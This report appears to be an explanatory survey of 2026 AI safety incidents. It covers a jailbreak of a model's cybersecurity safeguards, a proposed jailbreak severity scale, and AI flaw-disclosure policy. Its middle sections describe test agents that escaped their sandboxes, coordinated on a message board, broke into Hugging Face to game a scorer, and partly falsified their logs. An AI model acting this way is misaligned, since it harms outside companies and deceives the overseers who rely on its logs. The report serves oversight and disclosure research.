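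OpenAI's fix failed sooner than Grok's safeguards, but the people who got past it were specialists trying to break it, while ordinary users kept getting past Grok's for months. In *WIRED*'s June comparison, ChatGPT blocked the kind of request that Grok accepted, and Google's Gemini gave mixed results, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* says people have abused ChatGPT "far less visibly" at scale because of basic measures, such as filtering prompts before it makes an image. Some of that difference may be only in visibility, because ChatGPT shows its images to the person who asked for them. Outsiders have no public feed to sample, so they could not have produced a count like the ones for Grok.

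## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released. Within a day of hearing from Amazon, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with an additional safeguard. Anthropic maintained throughout that the flaw was minor, but it also opened a public channel for reports like Amazon's and proposed a scale for rating them.

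### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safety classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

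On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

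Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

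*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How far Amazon counts as an outsider

Amazon's researchers did not work for Anthropic, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic asked them to test Fable 5. But the two companies had close ties. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied most of its computing and offered competing AI models to its own cloud customers. Anthropic therefore paid Amazon for servers, but not for research. Amazon was also a Glasswing partner, and its researchers tested Mythos as well as Fable 5, which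 an ordinary customer could not have done.

These ties give Amazon conflicting interests, because an investor loses money when a government takes a company's best product off the market, while a competitor may gain. Some people online suspected a commercial motive, but no evidence for one has appeared. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it had first contacted Anthropic. Without that date, nobody can judge whether Amazon gave Anthropic a reasonable chance to respond before going to the government, as coordinated disclosure would require. Amazon would not confirm that it had done the research, telling reporters that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Anthropic later named Amazon as the source.

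Amazon was an outsider in the important sense that Anthropic did not control what happened to the finding. An invited evaluator would normally have needed Anthropic's consent to share it. But Amazon also had advantages that few outside researchers have. Rehberger had to build a complete attack before Microsoft took his report on Copilot seriously, whereas Amazon's chief executive could take a finding directly to the White House. The case is therefore weak evidence of what an academic or a small security firm could achieve with the same report.

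### What the finding proved

The administration's public case came mostly from unnamed officials. They said Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that threatened national security, and they called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

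Anthropic replied on June 12 that it had seen the technique identify only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic also found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

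According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon found the behavior in every leading model it tested, including its own. If that is right, Amazon's results support Anthropic more strongly than Anthropic's own tests do, because Amazon had raised the alarm and had no reason to play down its finding.

These comparisons show that the reported technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but they do not settle the administration's main worry, which was how much more of Mythos someone might reach by bypassing the same safeguards. A weak model that performs the same task is no threat if it can do little else. Fable 5's classifiers restricted access to one of the world's most capable hacking systems, so a small gap in them could matter more.

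Anthropic's answer depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached a task inside the margin, but the dangerous abilities beyond it remained blocked.

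The evidence on those inner defenses is mixed. Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But CNAS points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours that April, and the US government did not restrict that model. The government seems to have based its decision less on how serious the jailbreak was than on how capable it thought the model was.

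### Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She had created Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She concluded that the researchers had made the kind of request people who defend software make every day, and that the model had helped them as it should.

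Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only flaws that were already public or they had planted themselves, so the report contained no new vulnerabilities in real software. She considered the order "a misread of the research paper". She objected partly because she had seen this kind of mistake before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on arms and technology exports, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris spent years in the US group that negotiated exemptions for defenders.

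That experience qualified her to judge the order, but it also meant she had opposed similar rules long before she read the report. Anthropic had also chosen her as its reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her factual claims are still fairly reliable, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted her.

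About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it, and Kahn lists employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe among the signers. The signers argued that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code in much the same way, and that the order deprived defenders of the best tool. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their signatures show how much defenders valued the model but add little support for her reading of the finding.

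Her involvement may also have made the dispute worse. According to Kahn, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". It did not help that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the US cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election, vouched for her analysis. An outside reviewer is supposed to settle this kind of technical disagreement, but one side rejected her for her presumed politics rather than for anything she had said about the report.

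Moussouris wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. In a partial test of that prediction, Anthropic later blocked the behavior, but doing so made the model worse for defenders.

### What Anthropic changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot weigh these false alarms against the benefit. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards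 and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the order looks harder to justify, but this account of its opinion comes from Anthropic. Moussouris titled a later post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

The second change was a public program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports from security researchers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that the program's terms are unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. The program does not pay researchers, although Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid channels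 could tempt a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government. Before releasing a model that is a major advance in an area affecting national security, it will give government testers expanded access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff will work alongside them. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Much of this extended existing arrangements, since Anthropic had cooperated with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the government had helped test Fable 5. The scale of the access and the duty to report are new, and both depend on Anthropic keeping its promises.

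### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to resolve partly because companies and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Raters score each jailbreak separately on four criteria.

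| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or other available models can do the same | The output speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it |
| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
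| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The company can raise the resulting level but not lower it. It might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could block the jailbreak soon. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of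 the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind taught in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Capability gain matters more than the other criteria because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of the flaw, the capability gain would have been large because no other tool could have found it. The rater would then have added the scores for breadth, ease and discoverability, and given the jailbreak a serious rating.

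Now suppose that someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw. The model behaves the same way, but Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. The rating is therefore CJS-0, even if the technique is easy and widely shared online.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, or close to it, because Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit and several could find the same vulnerabilities. This rating would support the position Anthropic had already taken in its dispute with the government. That does not make the criterion wrong, since an attacker gains nothing from jailbreaking one model to get what another provides without a jailbreak. But a company that rates jailbreaks of its own models also decides which tools count as widely available, and it has an interest in counting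 more of them.

The baseline also moves as models improve. If several companies release models that can find dangerous vulnerabilities on request, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in another model will score zero, however much damage attackers do with it. The scale measures the danger that one jailbreak adds, but a government may care more about the total danger.

The discoverability criterion can also disadvantage researchers who report privately. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. The score describes the immediate danger accurately, but a privately reported finding may be rated lower, and perhaps handled more slowly, than one posted online.

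Critics from computer security have warned against relying on a single rating. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that software severity scores became a poor guide to which flaws to fix because they left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what the affected system did. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shopping chatbot, and Anthropic's four criteria do not account for that difference. The article also favors having an independent body own the scale and suggests OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project.

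CNAS had proposed criteria on June 26, before Anthropic announced its own. Three are similar to Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also throughout a long task by an AI agent. More important, CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it themselves. This process could have shown within days whether weaker models did the same as Fable 5, without anyone having to take Anthropic's or Amazon's word for it.

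### Whether the flaw or the government caused the changes

Anthropic's account makes it hard to attribute the new classifier to the flaw itself. On the day of the order, and again when Fable 5 returned, the company said it considered the finding harmless. Yet it trained the classifier to block the behavior, knowing this would annoy paying customers. If Anthropic believed its own assessment, it had little reason to do this unless the government's approval depended on it.

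The timing leaves some doubt. Only three days passed between the release and the order, and Microsoft had taken months to fix comparable flaws reported in Copilot. Anthropic might have adjusted the classifier as routine work, since it says it keeps updating its safeguards as it learns of new jailbreaks. But it considered this finding minor and would probably have given it low priority.

Anthropic's treatment of another critic suggests as much. Around the same time, an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because the researcher had only got the model to continue past its conversational refusals and had not defeated the separate classifiers. Anthropic may well have been right, and the two claims were different, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, Anthropic considered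 both findings minor and built a new safeguard only for the one that had reached the White House.

A better comparison is between the cybersecurity reporting program and Anthropic's older program for jailbreaks that help people make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers must apply to join the older program and sign an NDA, and they cannot disclose even resolved flaws without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains the difference. After the government suspended Fable 5 over cybersecurity, Anthropic needed to show that it handled cybersecurity reports well, and it faced no similar demand over biology. Another possible explanation is that details of a biological jailbreak may be more dangerous to publish. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but it is a weaker reason for restricting any mention of a flaw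 that Anthropic has already fixed.

The promises about government testing have the most mixed origins. By the end of June, Anthropic had been discussing them with officials for about ten weeks, and a presidential order on advanced AI had appeared on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. The withdrawal probably made the promises firmer and brought them sooner, but some version of them was already coming.

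Anthropic faced commercial pressure as well as pressure from the government. While Fable 5 was offline, some business customers began moving to cheaper models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, according to Resilient Cyber. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to defy the White House. Whatever Anthropic thought of this report, it had good reasons to want an agreed scale before the next one.

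The government could not have reacted without Amazon's report, but its response was out of proportion to the flaw. The recall was suited to a grave danger, even though several weaker models could reproduce Amazon's finding.

### What remained by December

Within two months of Fable 5's return, Anthropic loosened the restriction at the center of the dispute. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Moussouris had said defenders needed this kind of help. The new version raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. It still blocked riskier work, and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was even better at hacking.

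Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped to draft the severity scale, but as far as published accounts show, none of them has adopted it for its own models, and neither has any other company. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the effort and to extend it beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic links to the scale in the document for Fable 5.1, where it reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak".

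## The 2026 agent break-ins and the investigators whom companies let in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it. OpenAI then let outside investigators read the agents' written reasoning, which no outsider could otherwise have obtained. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into other companies too.

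### Who noticed the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. Instead, many got online, communicated through an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

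| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet against the rules |
| July 4–8 | Agents crash an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the message board, and resumes testing |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board and break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
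| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has informed law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity in its own network |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face, notifies the company and tells the public |

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI knew even less, judging by its July 17 inquiry, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

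In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the break-in. OpenAI might have traced the attack without that disclosure, and it could then have settled the matter privately. That was much harder once Hugging Face had gone public and called in the police. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response. The people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

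### The terms of METR's investigation

METR had just proposed that companies log their agents' misbehavior and have independent researchers investigate the worst incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations, The Decoder reported. On July 29 OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack. Six resembled questions from METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behavior.

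Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, carried out the investigation.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Two days planned, six in the end, over three visits |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
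| Not available | The main model involved, and direct access to OpenAI's data |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information |

OpenAI used its right to redact. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

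The limits on which dates and questions METR could examine were a bigger restriction. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and in the week after July 13 they took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. METR could not investigate either episode or assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs, so its investigation covered the agents' conduct in detail but little of the company's.

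OpenAI relaxed the terms when METR found them too restrictive. At first it supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent and one of the main organizers. If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR would have misunderstood who was coordinating the work.

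### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and a few refused. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. The agents that joined often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead mostly because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test, and they tended to help other agents when asked.

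OpenAI had announced in July that its models broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

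At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed an interest in falsifying the logs of their own actions, and about 7% did so on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone investigating the attack would rely on the same logs.

The test's design made matters worse. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task can do little except look for a way to cheat. OpenAI's analysis supports this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

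Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, too long for METR's three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators on purpose. The number of agents on the message board is still fairly reliable because it comes largely from a simple text search, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking are less reliable.

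### How other companies came to disclose

| Company | When its models broke in | How the company found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | It searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic's report of July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | It was gathering records for METR | Anthropic's report of September 9 |
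| Meta | During testing of its Muse Spark 1.1 model | Unclear | A news report, which Meta confirmed on August 5 |
| Google | May 2026 | It was informed at the end of July | A news report, which Google confirmed on September 18 |

Anthropic's first disclosure has the clearest cause. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's announcement. It started on July 23, went through 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day. It had reached two of the three organizations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed, so the break-ins might never have been discovered without OpenAI's announcement.

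The fourth incident is the best evidence that inviting investigators can expose something the company has missed. Anthropic's first search had overlooked the set of records containing this break-in. The company came across them in August while preparing material for METR, before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

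Anthropic also changed its explanation after further research of its own. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been wrongly told they had no internet access and seemed to think the real companies were part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

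Meta and Google disclosed the break-ins only after journalists had found out. The Information reported Meta's case, citing people familiar with it. A Meta spokesperson then blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside firm running the test, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google had known about its three break-ins for about seven weeks when The Wall Street Journal reported them. It had decided it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

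As far as published accounts show, no legal duty prompted any of these announcements. An August 7 letter from the office of a US senator from Delaware called for federal disclosure requirements and standards for testing and containment (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

Irregular was also the testing partner in Anthropic's case and in Google's, which Kerns (2026) describes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. The three companies' incidents are therefore not independent. Anthropic contacted Irregular on July 27, and Irregular began its own investigation, which may be how Google learned of its break-ins a few days later. But sharing a contractor does not excuse the companies, since none of them is known to have noticed the break-ins as they happened. Anthropic, unlike Meta, said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

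### What changed in testing

OpenAI locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it intended to release. On August 26 its largest planned run was still on hold. It also built more isolated sandboxes and restricted their internet access.

The most important change was probably in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.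 In October, after another invited review, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI extended the monitoring.

Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests on July 23 and later resumed them with software that blocks an attempted escape and ends the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists what the company now asks of outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It asks them to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before every test, check that the task can be solved, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, the statement that the model has no access becomes false and may lead the model to treat whatever it finds online as simulated, but the instruction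 not to access the internet still applies.

Both companies tied these changes to the break-ins, and the timing fits. The break-ins may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and Anthropic had been strengthening its general security since April. But Anthropic acknowledged that this earlier work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July review found the problem.

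It is too early to say how well the changes will hold up. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still too often for a company to rely on them to act safely if a sandbox failed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

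### Lawsuits and regulators

Governments mostly acted after these changes. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In October The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

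OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their main changes by the end of August, so neither the lawsuit nor the investigations can have caused them, though fear of such action may have. A company whose software has just broken into another business can expect lawsuits and investigations, and prompt repairs will look better in court than slow ones. From October onward, official pressure is a stronger alternative explanation for anything the companies do.

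### What access is worth

Hugging Face had full records of what the agents did on its servers but could not tell who had sent them or what their goal was. METR could determine both because it read the agents' reasoning. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt the agents had received. METR filled that gap by confirming that OpenAI had instructed them to use only the intended method, so OpenAI had not simply told them to win by any means.

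In exchange for access, METR accepted that OpenAI would decide what it could investigate and have the final say on nonpublic details. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, but readers could easily assume that METR had vouched for it because both organizations published on August 26. The journalists who exposed Meta's and Google's cases needed no one's permission, but they could say little about why the models had acted as they did.

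Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. An investigator could use this access to ask how training had shaped the models, a question OpenAI's agreement excluded. But Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, as it did when it promised the US government wider testing access after the Fable 5 dispute, and the next company may offer less. METR had no access for the week when OpenAI's agents took control of part of the company's research network, and the main public account of that week is OpenAI's own.

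## How AI flaws can be reported, and what protects those who report them

METR could read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI agreed to give it access. Most people who find a flaw in an AI system have no such agreement. They have to work out whom to tell and whether the company wants that kind of report, and they may lose their account or be sued for investigating. The software industry has mostly settled these questions, and AI companies have adopted many of its practices for flaws that resemble ordinary security holes, but far fewer for jailbreaks and harmful answers.

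| | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | To the maker, or to the CERT Coordination Center, which takes reports about any maker's product | More than a third of AI vendors publish no channel, and others send reports about AI behavior to a separate form or address |
| What is in scope | Flaws that let someone break into a system, damage it or steal from it | Usually the same flaws. Many companies exclude jailbreaks and false or harmful answers |
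| Legal protection | Many companies offer a safe harbor, and US prosecutors have a policy against charging good-faith security research | Many safe harbors cover only security, and the prosecutors' policy may not cover tests for other harms |
| Right to publish | Usually after a fix or a deadline, though some bug bounties require silence | Often the same for security flaws. The main jailbreak bounties require the company's consent |
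| One flaw, many companies | A coordinator can warn all the affected makers under one embargo | The finder usually has to report to each company separately |

### Who accepts reports about AI

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the 2026 version of Piao, Li and Woods's vendor study, covers 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers searched bug bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the standard file in which a site can list its security contact, and found 168 policies. Forty-eight companies mentioned AI in theirs. The researchers analyzed those policies in detail and used archived copies to trace how the wording had changed.

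| Position | Vendors | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 that add AI to their ordinary rules, and 8 that send AI reports to a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 whose own policies do not mention AI, and 49 that use a bounty platform whose form has AI categories |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 with no reporting channel at all, and 7 that refuse AI reports |

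An earlier draft gave the proactive share as 16%, but 46 of 264 is 17%.

The labels make the companies' attitudes look more distinct than they are. Only seven vendors refuse AI reports, and most of the "restrictive" group has no channel for software flaws either. Silent vendors may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. Proactive vendors may still reject reports of the most serious AI flaws. Google and Meta are among the nine most encouraging companies, but both exclude jailbreaks.

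Policies that mention a type of flaw are most likely to accept reports of it if it resembles a traditional security problem or threatens the company's own property. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, accepted reports of that. Only three of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

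Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 security papers and 320 incidents involving the vendors that mentioned AI. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for attacks on language models. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

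The researchers say only that vendors "may" have lagged behind academic research and real-world events, because a company can accept AI reports under general rules or fix flaws privately. The incident data also have the usual bias toward newsworthy failures. At least one date looks wrong, since the study lists Asana, a maker of work-management software, as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020, two years before Willison coined the term.

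The study's policy data end in August 2025, and OpenAI has since widened its rules. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as an agent taking a harmful action (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are still excluded, but OpenAI occasionally runs private programs for particular kinds of jailbreaks, such as those that produce dangerous biological information. Researchers have to apply to join these programs.

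### From the 2024 proposal to HackerOne's safe harbor

Testing whether a chatbot will produce dangerous material usually means asking for it, which the company's terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and described how these rules affect research. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Some researchers chose milder tests to avoid trouble, and many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. These reports come from the authors and their colleagues, so they leave out anyone deterred from the work altogether.

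Researchers also risk lawsuits. A company could sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law X used against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, or under a section of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. OpenAI has argued in court that *The New York Times* hacked its product to gather evidence for a copyright suit.

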